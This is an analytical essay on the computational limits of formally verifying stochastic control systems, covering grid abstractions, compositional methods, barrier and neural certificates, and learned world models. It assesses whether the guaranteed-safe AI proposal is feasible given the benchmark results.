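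SySCoRe 2.0, the version in the 2025 competition, gives such a bound as two numbers: ε, the allowed distance between the outputs, and δ, the maximum probability of exceeding that distance at each step. The tool gets both from a coupling, which treats the large and small models as if they ran side by side and pairs their random disturbances to keep the outputs as close as possible. It then keeps a margin of ε from the edge of every safe or target region on the small model's grid and subtracts δ at each step of the backward recursion.

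For the four-variable building, the small model has two variables and 4 million cells. Shrinking the model introduced errors of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0054, and the grid added 0.022 to ε. Together they use up 0.122 of the half-degree tolerance. Five moves link the six time steps, and (1 − 0.0054)⁵ is 0.973, the probability that Abate and colleagues report. Almost all of the shortfall from 1 therefore comes from shrinking the model, as in the 2021 results for the seven-variable building. A new filtering technique had already halved δ, and without it the probability was 0.946.

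Reduction works only if the reduced model has very few variables. According to Mathiesen and colleagues, SySCoRe can only grid systems with two variables. The seven-variable building model, once reduced to two variables, needed a grid of 9 million cells, or about 3,000 along each axis. Adding a third variable at the same resolution would require 27 billion cells. Run time can also grow faster than the number of cells. Increasing the grid from 9 million to 16 million cells raised the run time from 71 to 259 seconds.

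SySCoRe needs so many cells because it tracks a single probability for each transition and accounts for the error separately, whereas interval models build the error into the limits. Mathiesen and colleagues compared the two on a two-variable parking problem with a horizon of 100 steps and no model reduction. SySCoRe had an average error of 0.006 using 600 intervals per axis and 115 MB of memory. The decoupled model had an average error of 0.007 using 150 intervals per axis and 938 MB. SySCoRe therefore used about an eighth of the memory in two dimensions, but in seven dimensions, four times as many intervals per axis would mean 4⁷, or about 16,000, times as many cells.

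The two methods could be combined by reducing a system first and then making a decoupled model of what is left. A 50-variable system that shrinks to seven would then be feasible to verify. But the building model probably shrinks so far because its specification concerns one temperature, and a specification that covered every way of harming people would presumably require keeping far more variables.

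### Verifying the parts of a network separately

Compositional verification avoids a joint grid. If 500 connected subsystems each have one variable divided into ten intervals, a joint grid has 10⁵⁰⁰ cells, while separate grids have 5,000 cells in total. But the subsystems influence one another, so an error in the model of one spreads to the rest.

Majid Zamani, Abolfazl Lavaei (an organiser of the competition's stochastic category) and their co-authors developed much of the theory for stochastic networks. One of their tools is a small-gain condition, which requires an error that travels around any loop in the network to come back smaller than it started. Suppose an error of 1 degree in the model of room A causes an error of at most 0.5 degrees in room B, and vice versa. An error that travels from A to B and back returns at no more than a quarter of its size, so the total error in A stays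 below 1 / (1 − 0.25), or about 1.33 degrees. If each room passed on 1.2 degrees for every degree it received, the error would come back 1.44 times as large and could grow without limit. *Compositional (In)Finite Abstractions for Large-Scale Interconnected Stochastic Systems* (2018) uses a version of the condition that also allows influences not proportional to the error.

Adding subsystems can make such a condition harder to satisfy. In a network of 500 subsystems where each affects all the others, a simple check that adds up the influences on each subsystem passes only if they average less than about 0.002. Dissipativity conditions are an alternative that treats the mismatch between a subsystem and its model somewhat like energy. Each subsystem gets a function that measures its stored mismatch, with a limit on how much can flow in through its connections. The flows must then balance across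 the whole network. *From Dissipativity Theory to Compositional Abstractions of Interconnected Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that this can give results that do not depend on the number of subsystems, but only for certain patterns of connection.

This approach has handled far larger systems than any joint grid has. *Compositional Abstraction of Large-Scale Stochastic Systems* (2019) reports finite models for a fully interconnected network of 500 nonlinear subsystems, with guaranteed limits on how far the network's output is likely to stray from its model's. *Compositional Construction of Infinite Abstractions for Networks of Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) combines dissipativity with model reduction to shrink three nonlinear subsystems with a total of 222 variables to a model with three variables. That model is "infinite" because its variables are still continuous, so it would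 still need a grid.

These guarantees concern the accuracy of a model. They can be turned into a safety probability only if the task can also be split up. Keeping every room between 19 and 21 °C splits into one task per room. Keeping the building's total power use below a limit splits only if each room gets a fixed share, and then a cold room cannot use the power a warm one leaves over.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that, in methods that learn from data, the bound for a network also has to combine the subsystems' probabilities, by multiplication or otherwise, along with factors that reflect how sharply the system responds to changes. If 500 independent subsystems are each safe with a probability of 0.999, the probability that all of them are safe is only about 0.61. To guarantee 0.999 for the network by adding up the risks, each subsystem's probability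 of failure can be at most 2 in a million. Splitting the network then replaces one infeasible grid with 500 rare-event problems, and the competition's results suggest that grids are bad at those even with a single variable.

More recent work is smaller and aims for a stronger result. Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, control the temperature in a ten-room building and in rings of six to 14 rooms. With more than a few rooms, their method was much faster than building one joint model, and the joint method failed beyond ten rooms. Most earlier compositional methods for stochastic systems guarantee only that a controller that works in the model also works in the real system. Saharsh and colleagues prove a relation that runs both ways, so a failure to find a controller in the model is also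 evidence about the real system. With a one-way relation, the failure may only mean that the model is too coarse.

They achieve this only under strong assumptions. The noise must be bounded, and the system must be incrementally stable. In an incrementally stable system, two copies that start in different states and receive the same inputs move closer together over time, apart from a limited effect of the noise. A heated room behaves like this, because a warm room and a cool room with the same heating end up at similar temperatures. A balanced pole and an epidemic in its early stages do not.

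Their guarantee also bounds the average distance, or the average of some power of it, rather than a probability. If the average distance between the network and its noise-free model is at most 0.1 degrees, the probability that it exceeds 0.5 degrees at a given moment could be as high as 0.2. Summed over five moments, that bound reaches 1, which is vacuous. Bounds on higher powers of the distance do better because they give large deviations more weight.

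Other researchers combine certificates for the parts of a system instead of combining grids. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025), for example, does this with a small-gain condition. This approach also requires the parts to have limited influence on each other.

### Whether the cost is inherent

In the large successes, the parts influence one another only in limited ways, and many are small and tend to settle down on their own. Repetition also helps, because one model can serve for every identical part, and engineers can rearrange the parts without starting again. The number of variables in such a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Verifying a ring of 14 similar rooms is closer to analysing one room carefully and checking the connections than to verifying an arbitrary system with 14 variables. Likewise, the network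 of 500 subsystems does not show that anyone could verify an arbitrary system with 500 variables.

There are good reasons to think that no method can avoid exponential growth in computation in every case as dimensions are added. Suppose a verifier can only test a system at chosen states, and its only other information is that nearby states behave similarly. If each of n dimensions is divided into k intervals, the state space has kⁿ cells, and a dangerous region one cell wide could lie in any cell the verifier has not tested. Ruling it out takes at least one test per cell, or kⁿ tests, whatever the method. This applies to any world model that is a black box to the verifier, which is one reason guaranteed-safe AI needs models whose structure a verifier can use.

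That argument does not apply when the system's equations are given explicitly, but another one does. The rules of a system with n on/off variables can encode any logic puzzle with n yes/no unknowns, so that the system enters an unsafe state exactly when its current state solves the puzzle. Proving the system safe from every starting state then means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Most computer scientists believe that no method can do this quickly for all puzzles. Adding continuous variables and noise does not make the general problem easier.

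Limited connections between variables do not by themselves remove this problem. Nazeri and colleagues point out that a compact description of a system's transitions does not guarantee a compact solution or a tractable planning problem. In a row of rooms that exchange heat only with their neighbours, each room's next temperature depends on at most three current temperatures. But the safety of one room over ten steps depends on rooms up to ten places away, so the table of values V_k soon has to cover the temperatures of all the rooms. Decoupled models shrink the description of the transitions but not this table. The compositional methods avoid the full table only by assuming that distant influences fade or cancel out.

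These arguments concern the hardest cases, and engineers rarely build machines that encode logic puzzles. They can also make a system easier to verify, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, by keeping its parts separate and the influences between them weak. Engineers can do this for a building or a power grid, but much less for the surroundings of a general AI system, whose connections nobody designed and which the system's own actions may change.

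## Proof certificates as an alternative to grids, and what long horizons do to them

A proof certificate bounds a probability without dividing the state space into a grid. It is a function of the state with a few properties that together imply the bound. If the function has a short formula, a tool may be able to prove those properties for the whole state space at once. Tools have found such certificates for stochastic systems with up to six variables. The simplest certificates give weaker guarantees with every additional time step. The most flexible ones are neural networks, but checking them requires a grid again.

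### How a barrier certificate bounds the risk

A barrier certificate B assigns every state a number that is never negative, a kind of danger score. PRoTECT, the tool that Wooding and colleagues built, searches for a function with three properties:

1. At every permitted starting state, B is at most γ.
2. At every unsafe state, B is at least λ, where λ is larger than γ.
3. From any state, the expected value of B after one step is at most c higher than its present value.

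The probability of becoming unsafe within T steps is then at most (γ + cT)/λ.

The proof adds to the score an allowance of c for each remaining step, so the total at step k is B(x_k) + c(T − k). This total starts at γ + cT or less. Its expected value never rises, because at each step the score grows by at most c on average and the allowance shrinks by c. If each run stops when the system first becomes unsafe, or at step T if it never does, the expected total at stopping is still at most γ + cT. The total is at least λ in runs that become unsafe and at least zero in the others, so λ times the probability of becoming unsafe is at most γ + cT.

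The three-state chain for the heated room has a simple certificate, which scores comfortable as 0, warm as 0.25 and overheated as 1. We assume that an overheated room stays overheated. From comfortable, the expected next score is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. From warm, it is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.275. The score therefore grows by an average of 0.025 per step from either state. For a room that starts comfortable, γ is 0, λ is 1 and c is 0.025, so the certificate bounds the risk over three steps at 0.075, compared with an actual risk of 0.044.

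None of the three properties refers to a particular time step, so a tool can prove them once, whereas the backward recursion has to update its table at every step. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a key advantage of the method.

### What a longer horizon costs

Leaving out time introduces the term cT, which grows with the horizon. For the discrete-time Van der Pol oscillator, Abate and colleagues list γ = 0.006, λ = 0.04 and c = 0.000403. Taken at face value, these constants give the following guarantees.

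| Horizon (steps) | Upper bound on risk | Certified probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 85 | Above 1 | 0 (vacuous) |

The PRoTECT paper uses a horizon of five steps of a tenth of a second each, so the guarantee covers half a second. If the horizon were extended, the guarantee would become vacuous after 8.5 seconds. An undisturbed oscillator of this type completes one cycle in about 6.7 seconds.

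A certificate refitted to a longer horizon may do better, because the optimiser can slow the score's growth by letting it start higher. For example, a hypothetical second certificate for the oscillator with γ = 0.008 and c = 0.0002 would certify only 0.775 over five steps, but 0.70 over 20.

Part of the decline comes from the problem itself. In an example from Mazouz and colleagues, each variable keeps 95 per cent of its value at every step and receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One of the variables must stay between −1 and 1. It is certain to leave that range eventually, even though the probability of leaving at each step can be as low as 1.5 × 10⁻²³. The same is true of any bounded safe set under Gaussian noise that no controller cancels. A certificate with c = 0 would prove a positive probability of staying safe forever, so none can exist for this system. If the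 noise could never exceed 0.05 in either direction, the variable would never leave its range, and a certificate with c = 0 would exist.

The rest of the decline comes from the certificate. For the same variable, B = x² has all three properties. Its expected next value is 0.9025x² + 0.01, so its expected growth is at most 0.01 per step. If x starts at 0, the risk over ten steps is therefore at most 0.1. Using x⁴ instead lowers the bound to 0.043. The actual risk is between one and two in 10,000, so both bounds are more than 200 times too high.

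The three-state chain shows the same loss over a longer period. At 40 steps, its certificate bounds the risk at 40 × 0.025 = 1, which is vacuous, and no other choice of scores gives a tighter bound. The actual probability of safety is still about 0.36. The bound is loose because it adds the full 0.025 for every run at every step, even though a run that has already failed cannot fail again.

A certificate that may change from step to step avoids this loss. If V_k is the probability of staying safe from step k onwards, then 1 − V_k works as a score that never grows on average, and its starting value is the exact risk. But finding V_k at every step requires the backward recursion, with all the computational demands of a grid.

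A long guarantee requires a very small c/λ. Suppose an AI system acts once a second for a year, or about 32 million times, and must stay safe with probability 0.999. Then c/λ can be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The smallest value among PRoTECT's 2025 results, for the four-variable building, is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. This is about a million times too large, although nobody had fitted the certificate to such a long horizon.

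### What PRoTECT certified

PRoTECT looks for polynomial certificates, and the system's equations must also be polynomials. It relies on the fact that a sum of squares cannot be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive everywhere, and nobody has to test individual values of x. The tool rewrites each of the three properties as a requirement that a polynomial be a sum of squares. A standard optimiser then searches for suitable coefficients.

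Abate and colleagues report seven results from 2025, all without a controller that the tool designed.

| System | Variables | Degree of B | Horizon | Reported probability of safety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated room, discrete time | 1 | 2 | Not given | 0.999 | 0.12 s |
| Heated room, continuous time | 1 | 2 | Not given | 0.999 | 0.10 s |
| Van der Pol, discrete time | 2 | 6 | 5 steps | 0.80 | 15 s |
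| Van der Pol, continuous time | 2 | 6 | 13 time units | 0.80 | 2.7 s |
| Anaesthesia | 3 | 2 | 10 seconds | 0.95 | 1.9 s |
| Integrator chain | 3 | 4 | 5 steps | 0.75 | 32 s |
| Building | 4 | 2 | 10 steps | 0.999 | 2.2 s |

The speed is impressive, but several of the results fail a check by hand. In the integrator chain, every variable may start anywhere between −10 and 10, and the chain is unsafe when any of them leaves the range from −10.1 to 10.1. Suppose the three variables start at 0, 10 and 5. The second variable increases by a tenth of the third, so its average after one step is about 10.5. The chain is then unsafe with probability about 0.9, so the probability that it stays safe for five steps is at most about 0.1, yet the reported guarantee of 0.75 is supposed to hold from every permitted start.

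The oscillator has a similar problem. Both of its variables can start anywhere between −4.5 and 4.5, and it is unsafe when either passes 5. From a start at (−1, 4.5) without noise, the printed equation takes the second variable to 4.60, 4.98 and then 5.48, making the oscillator unsafe at the third step. The uniform noise in Wooding and colleagues' version is at most 0.02 per step, too little to prevent this. The continuous-time version has the same regions and also passes 5 from that start without noise. The discrepancy is smaller for anaesthesia, where the printed constants give 0.93 over ten steps instead of 0.95.

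It's unclear whether the errors are in the certificates or in the descriptions of what the tool analysed. Rounding in the optimiser is one possible cause. The chain's state space extends to 11 in each direction, so an error of one ten-millionth in the coefficient of a fourth power changes B by about 0.0015 at the edge, which is a fifth of λ. Whatever the cause, these figures are not reliable evidence that anyone has certified the systems as described.

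Some of the correct results may also prove little. In 2024, Wooding and colleagues took 25 minutes to obtain a safety probability of 0.99 for a three-room building. The rooms start at 17 to 18 °C, the outside air is at 10 °C, and the equations include no heater. The building counts as unsafe only if all three rooms reach at least 29 °C within three five-minute steps.

Their results also show that optimising the certificate can greatly raise the safety probability it guarantees. For a two-variable oscillator over five steps, the first certificate that satisfied the conditions guaranteed a safety probability of only 0.02. Minimising the bound on the probability of failure raised this to 0.88 in about the same time. For a four-variable system, the guaranteed probability rose from 0.05 to 0.99.

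### How the search grows

A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients. For a fixed degree, this number grows much more slowly with n than the number of cells in a grid.

| Variables | Grid cells at ten per axis | Coefficients, degree 2 | Coefficients, degree 4 | Coefficients, degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 6 | 15 | 28 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 15 | 70 | 210 |
| 7 | 10 million | 36 | 330 | 1,716 |
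| 50 | 10⁵⁰ | 1,326 | 316,251 | 32 million |

A certificate of degree 2 for a linear system with 50 variables is feasible to compute, if one exists. Degree 4 is much harder, because a standard optimiser works with a matrix that has one row and one column for each coefficient of the polynomial it is matching. At degree 4 there are 316,251 coefficients, so the matrix would take up about 800 GB.

Nonlinear equations make the search larger still. The third property evaluates B at the next state, so the degree of B is multiplied by the degree of the equations. The oscillator's equations have degree 3, so with a certificate of degree 6 the tool has to handle a polynomial of degree 18. That polynomial has 190 coefficients in two variables and would have 480,700 in seven.

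Wooding and colleagues timed PRoTECT on three related systems without randomness. It took 1.3 seconds with four variables, 17 with six and 172 with eight. If every two extra variables multiplied the time by ten, 20 variables would take more than five years. If the time grew as the seventh power of the number of variables, which fits the three measurements about as well, 20 variables would take 29 hours. Seventh-power growth is more likely if the certificate's degree stays fixed, but larger systems may need higher degrees.

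FOSSIL, a tool that proposes certificates and revises them when it finds counterexamples, took 27.5, 11.6 and 21.3 seconds on the same three systems, with no clear growth in run time. However, Wooding and colleagues note that its search may never end and that it did not support stochastic systems.

StochasticBarrier.jl gives the newest results for stochastic systems. Mazouz and colleagues tested it on more than 30 cases with one to six variables, all with a ten-step horizon. The largest system was a linear model of a quadrotor drone. On the problems both tools could solve, PRoTECT was five to 1,000 times slower than StochasticBarrier.jl and often returned vacuous bounds for complex systems. PRoTECT's results also varied between runs, so Mazouz and colleagues averaged ten runs of each case.

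Better software also allowed higher degrees. An older MATLAB tool could not go beyond degree 12 and often certified only that the probability of safety was at least zero. StochasticBarrier.jl reached degree 30 and in some cases raised a bound from 0 to 1.0 (rounded). The horizon was always ten steps, so these results do not show how the certificates would perform over longer horizons.

The tool's best certificates were piecewise constant. Mazouz and colleagues divided the safe set into cells and gave each cell a constant score. These certificates consistently beat the polynomial ones. For a four-variable unicycle they gave useful bounds where polynomials gave none, and for nonlinear systems they were up to 100 times faster. But they require a grid and limits on the probability of moving between each pair of cells, just as an interval Markov decision process does, so their advantage over polynomials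 in four variables may not extend to ten variables.

### Certificates learned as neural networks

Many systems, including most with neural-network controllers, do not have polynomial equations, so researchers have trained neural networks to serve as certificates. The certificate is usually a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to prove that nonlinear systems with neural controllers stabilise with probability 1. Its certificates must fall by at least a fixed amount on average at each step, which also limits the average time to stabilise. If a certificate starts at 1, never becomes negative and falls by at least 0.01 per step on average, the system needs at most 100 steps on average.

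Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, apply a related certificate to reach-avoid problems. To prove that a system reaches its target safely with probability at least ρ, they need a positive function V with these properties:

1. V is at most 1 at every starting state.
2. V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
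3. Until the system reaches the target, V falls by at least some fixed amount on average at each step, wherever it is below 1/(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.99, the value at unsafe states must be at least 100. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and never rises on average has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100. Because the value keeps falling on average until the system reaches the target, the system cannot wander forever. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.99.

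This guarantee does not depend on the length of the horizon because the task ends when the system reaches its target, as in package delivery. It does not help with a system that has to stay safe indefinitely under Gaussian noise.

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to systems that must reach a region and then stay there. It illustrates this with an inverted pendulum that has a neural controller and two state variables, angle and speed. The method also learns from samples of how the system drifts and how strongly noise disturbs it, but a separate symbolic check proves the result.

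The certificate and its proof come from a loop between two programs, a learner and a verifier. In Badings and colleagues' version, it runs as follows:

1. Start with a controller from ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no guarantee.
2. Train a neural network to satisfy the three properties at many sampled states, and adjust the controller as well.
3. Cover the state space with cells and test a stricter version of the properties in each cell.
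4. If a test fails only because a cell is too large, split the cell and test again.
5. If a state violates the properties outright, return it to the learner as a counterexample and repeat from step 2.

The loop ends when every cell passes. The verifier has then proved the properties, regardless of how the training went. But the loop may run indefinitely without finding a certificate.

### Why neural certificates still need cells

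A neural certificate has no short formula from which a tool could prove the required properties for every state at once, and testing individual states leaves those in between unchecked. The verifier therefore divides the state space into cells and bounds how steeply the certificate can change. It tests the centre of each cell and requires a safety margin equal to the cell's size times that bound, so the rest of the cell must pass too.

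High probabilities make this difficult because they require steep certificates. For ρ = 0.999999, V must rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. If the two sets of states are one unit apart, the slope is about a million, so the cells have to be tiny. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8.

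In one of their examples, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension. The verifier therefore needs at least 3,600 times fewer cells with two variables and about 13 million times fewer with four. They also derive tighter limits on the slope of a network and split only the cells that fail. Together, these improvements let them certify reach-avoid probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent, a much stronger guarantee than most grid methods have achieved in the competition.

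The number of cells still grows with dimension. If the verifier used the cell size implied by that example throughout a region one unit wide in each direction, it would need a million cells for two variables, 3.4 billion for three and 16 trillion for four. At 100 million cells a second, four variables would take about 44 hours and five about 31 years. Splitting cells only where necessary would reduce these numbers by an amount that depends on the system.

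The verifier also divides the noise into cells to bound the expected value of V at the next state. If ten cells cover each source of noise, a system with four independent sources needs 10,000 evaluations for every cell of the state space. When every variable has its own noise, adding a variable therefore multiplies both the number of state cells and the number of evaluations per cell.

Dividing up the noise works only if it is bounded, which Badings and colleagues assume. For Gaussian noise, an engineer would have to cut off the tails and add the omitted risk, as in the 2019 building result. A cut at five standard deviations omits a probability of about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per draw. Over two draws, the omitted probability already exceeds the one-in-a-million risk that a 99.9999 per cent guarantee allows, and over 1,000 draws it is nearly 600 times that risk.

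Longer tasks can be split into stages. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) cites a 2023 method by Žikelić and others that learns separate policies with formal guarantees and composes them. Each stage then needs only its own certificate, but the probabilities multiply, so ten stages that each succeed with probability 0.99 guarantee a success probability of only about 0.90 for the whole task. Each stage's guarantee must also hold from every state in which the previous stage may end.

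Researchers are still extending certificates to more kinds of tasks. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cites another 2026 paper on supermartingale certificates for omega-regular specifications, which include recurring tasks like the patrol robot's. A certificate for such a task can avoid the horizon term.

### Whether certificates are cheap to check

Tegmark and Omohundro's case for AI-written proofs depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Polynomial certificates can come close to this ideal if the AI system supplies the squares as well as the polynomial, because the checker then only has to multiply out the squares and compare coefficients.

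For a polynomial of degree 4 in 50 variables, the squares can be written as a matrix with 1,326 rows and columns. Testing whether such a matrix represents a sum of squares takes about 800 million arithmetic operations, or roughly a second on a laptop. The full proof contains many such matrices, and exact arithmetic is slower, but checking still takes far less work than a search that needs an 800 GB matrix. An AI system that could guess the right polynomial and its squares would therefore be very useful.

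The squares are essential because deciding from the coefficients alone whether a polynomial of degree 4 ever becomes negative is hard in general, with no known method that is fast in every case. The competition's table gives only γ, λ and c for each PRoTECT result. These three numbers are not enough to confirm that a certificate is valid, but they can be enough to show that one is invalid, since that takes only one counterexample, such as the start at (0, 10, 5) or the start at (−1, 4.5).

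Checking a piecewise constant certificate takes less computation than a full backward recursion because the checker tests each cell once instead of once per step, but the horizon limits the saving. For a horizon of 1,000 steps, this could save up to 99.9 per cent of the work. At ten cells per axis, that would allow at most three more variables for the same amount of computation.

For neural certificates, checking often takes most of the computation. Badings and colleagues describe the existing procedure as conservative and computationally demanding, and their main contributions are ways to reduce that computation. A better learner could find flatter certificates that pass with larger cells. But even if an AI system produced perfect candidates instantly, the verifier would still have to cover the state space, which is the exponential part of the work.

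The same difficulty arises if the world model is a neural network, even when the certificate is a polynomial, because the checker must determine how the certificate's value changes over one step of the model. Mazouz and colleagues handle this for a learned pendulum model by dividing its two-variable state space into a grid and bounding the network between two linear functions in each cell.

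## How large a world model guaranteed-safe AI would need

To argue from the benchmarks against guaranteed-safe AI, one has to compare the size of the systems that tools can verify with the size of the world model that the proposal requires. The competition shows that tools can verify systems with roughly a handful of variables, or more if the system has a helpful structure. Dalrymple and colleagues don't say how large the world model must be. They say that it need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the safety specification and on where people use the AI system. Depending on the specification, the model needed ranges from almost none to more than anyone knows how to write down.

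### The range of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies each level to the heated room.

| Level | World model | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | A thermostat that learned by trial and error |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts temperatures |
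| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already trust | Software that proposes many equations and should give the textbook one enough weight |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Equations that heating engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A proof that the equation allows everything the laws of heat flow allow |
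| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | "The thermostat never asks for more than full power" |

The levels measure trust, regardless of a model's size. A Level 4 model of the room could be a single equation, while a Level 1 simulator of the same room could have millions of parameters. Level 5 needs no model, but it suits only specifications that, like the one in the table, concern what the thermostat does rather than what happens to the room.

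Developers might also mix levels within one AI system, modeling its sensors very strictly and its dealings with people much more loosely. Even a very strict model needs more than the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a perfect model of physical laws would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on the state of human cells, which someone has to measure.

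A world model with a short description can still make verification very hard, because the difficulty depends on how many situations the model allows, not on the length of its rules. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model may be simpler than the AI system acting in it, and note that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. This is true, and the rules fit on a page or two. But to prove that a policy never loses, a verifier has to cover every reply an opponent could make, and nobody has done this for chess from the opening position.

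### A town's water supply in three variables

The water network that Abate and colleagues introduced in 2025 shows how small an adequate model can be. Two pumping stations fill a water tower, and the town draws from it. The volume V in the tower changes over a time step t_s as follows:

V(t + t_s) = V(t) + t_s (q₁(t) + q₂(t) − d(t)),

where q₁ and q₂ are the flows from the pumps and d is the town's consumption. Abate and colleagues count three dimensions, one for the tower and one for each station. In the printed equation, only the volume depends on its own past. The other two variables might be needed to track how much each station has pumped, since each has a yearly limit.

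The numbers are for a laboratory rig whose tower must hold between 28 and 155 litres and whose pumps can each deliver up to 300 litres an hour. The consumption data come from the 3,700 customers in Bjerringbro and are scaled down to suit the rig.

The model leaves out almost everything about the town. It combines all the customers into one flow. It ignores the water's kinetic energy because the flow in the pipes settles much faster than the level in the tower. It also leaves out leaks, pump failures, contamination and tampering with the controls. Abate and colleagues chose the pumps' efficiencies arbitrarily.

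The model can still predict whether the tower will overflow or run too low to fight a fire, which is what it was built for. With a few more equations, it can also predict how much electricity the pumps use. It cannot predict whether the water is safe to drink or whether the town could cope with a burst main. Those depend on other variables, so measuring the same three more precisely would not help.

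So few variables are enough partly because the controller can measure the level and correct it. Suppose weekend consumption is 20 litres an hour higher than predicted. If the pumping plan were fixed in advance, the extra consumption would use up the tower's working range of 127 litres in less than seven hours. A controller that checks the level every 15 minutes finds only 5 litres missing each time and can replace them, so it never has to predict consumption more than a few minutes ahead.

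Small probabilities are difficult to estimate even here. If a certain surge in demand never occurred in 88 days of data, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it happens on fewer than about 3.4 per cent of days, or 12 days a year. This assumes that the days are independent and typical, but 88 days do not cover a full cycle of seasons. Showing from data alone that the daily probability is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 days, or eight years.

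### What an agent with internet access could affect

If an AI agent can browse the web, send messages, run code and spend money, and its specification is that it must not cause serious harm, its world model would have to cover at least four kinds of things.

| Part of the world | What the model has to describe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Software | How every program within reach responds to the agent | The agent can see little of the code, and a single laptop with 16 GB of memory stores over 100 billion bits |
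| People | How they react to messages, offers and advice | Nobody has equations for this, and people adapt |
| Institutions | How banks, courts, companies and markets reach decisions | Written rules describe only part of what they do |
| Other AI systems | How they respond, including to this agent | They may be as complex as the agent, and developers keep replacing them |

Software is the most promising of the four because its rules are exact. A narrower task also needs a much smaller world model. For an AI system that translates programs from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model that contains only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

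Human behaviour is harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest instead listing the ways a person might act, which keeps the model small but can make the guarantee useless.

Suppose an agent is about to send an email, and the world model allows the recipient to respond in any way, including by committing a terrible crime. A verifier that has to establish safety under every allowed response must reject this email and every other one. Perhaps one recipient in a million would actually react dangerously, but the lowest upper bound the verifier can certify on the probability of harm is 1.

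Developers could shorten the list of responses, but then they would need evidence about what people will not do. They could instead change the specification to cover only harm the agent causes, which would require the model to describe what the recipient would have done without the email. Either change reintroduces some of the psychology that the list was meant to avoid.

The trade-off resembles the one between wide and narrow cells in a grid. However, an engineer can get a tighter bound for the heated room by using narrower cells with the same equation, while a tighter bound for the email would require a more detailed model that nobody has.

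The agent also cannot correct errors as the water controller can. It cannot take back a message that someone has read or a password that has leaked. Its model would therefore have to predict the consequences of such actions much further ahead than 15 minutes.

### Attempts to verify learned models

Since nobody can write a model of all this by hand, developers would have to learn most of it from data. In machine learning, a world model is usually a neural network that predicts the results of an agent's actions. It often works with a latent state, a compressed summary of what the agent has observed.

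Although these summaries are much smaller than the world, they are still large for a verifier. The second version of Dreamer, a well-known family of learned world models, describes each moment partly with 32 variables that can each take 32 values, which allows about 10⁴⁸ combinations even without the network's continuous memory. By comparison, the largest grid any tool used for the seven-variable building in the 2025 competition had 16 million cells.

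Compression can also remove information that matters for safety. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something an agent needs to know to act safely. In one of its examples, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view. If the latent state has lost the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path. A model for an online sales agent could fail in the same way if it predicted sales well but did not record whether customers were misled.

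Researchers have verified learned models for small tasks. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* describes learning the finite model as an alternative to building it from equations, which scales poorly. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) gives a method for this:

1. Train a controller with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train an encoder that turns each state of the task into a short string of bits, and a model of how the bits change.
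3. Train a simpler copy of the controller that sees only the bits.
4. Estimate from samples how far the learned model is from the real task.
5. Verify the simpler controller in the learned model, which has finitely many states.

| Task | Variables | States in the learned model | Upper limit on the transition error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 |
| Swing a pendulum upright | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 |
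| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 512 | 0.40 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 |
| Land a spacecraft | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 |

The spacecraft has more variables than ten of the competition's twelve benchmarks. A grid with 16,384 cells in eight dimensions would have only three or four cells per axis, but the encoder can concentrate on the states the controller visits.

The weak point is the link between the learned model and the real task. If we read 0.13 as the chance at each step that the model and the spacecraft diverge, the probability that they still agree is 0.5 after five steps and 0.25 after ten. For the two-part arm, it is only 0.12 after two steps. This reading is rough. The figures are upper limits on the average error over the states the controller visits, so the true average may be smaller, but the error in a rare and dangerous state could be much larger. The limits also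 hold only with high confidence.

A learned model is least reliable where its developers have no data, and a planner may steer towards those places. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the true rewards are negative. The controller that gathered the data almost never went there, so the error barely affected training. A new controller that relies on the model will head for that region.

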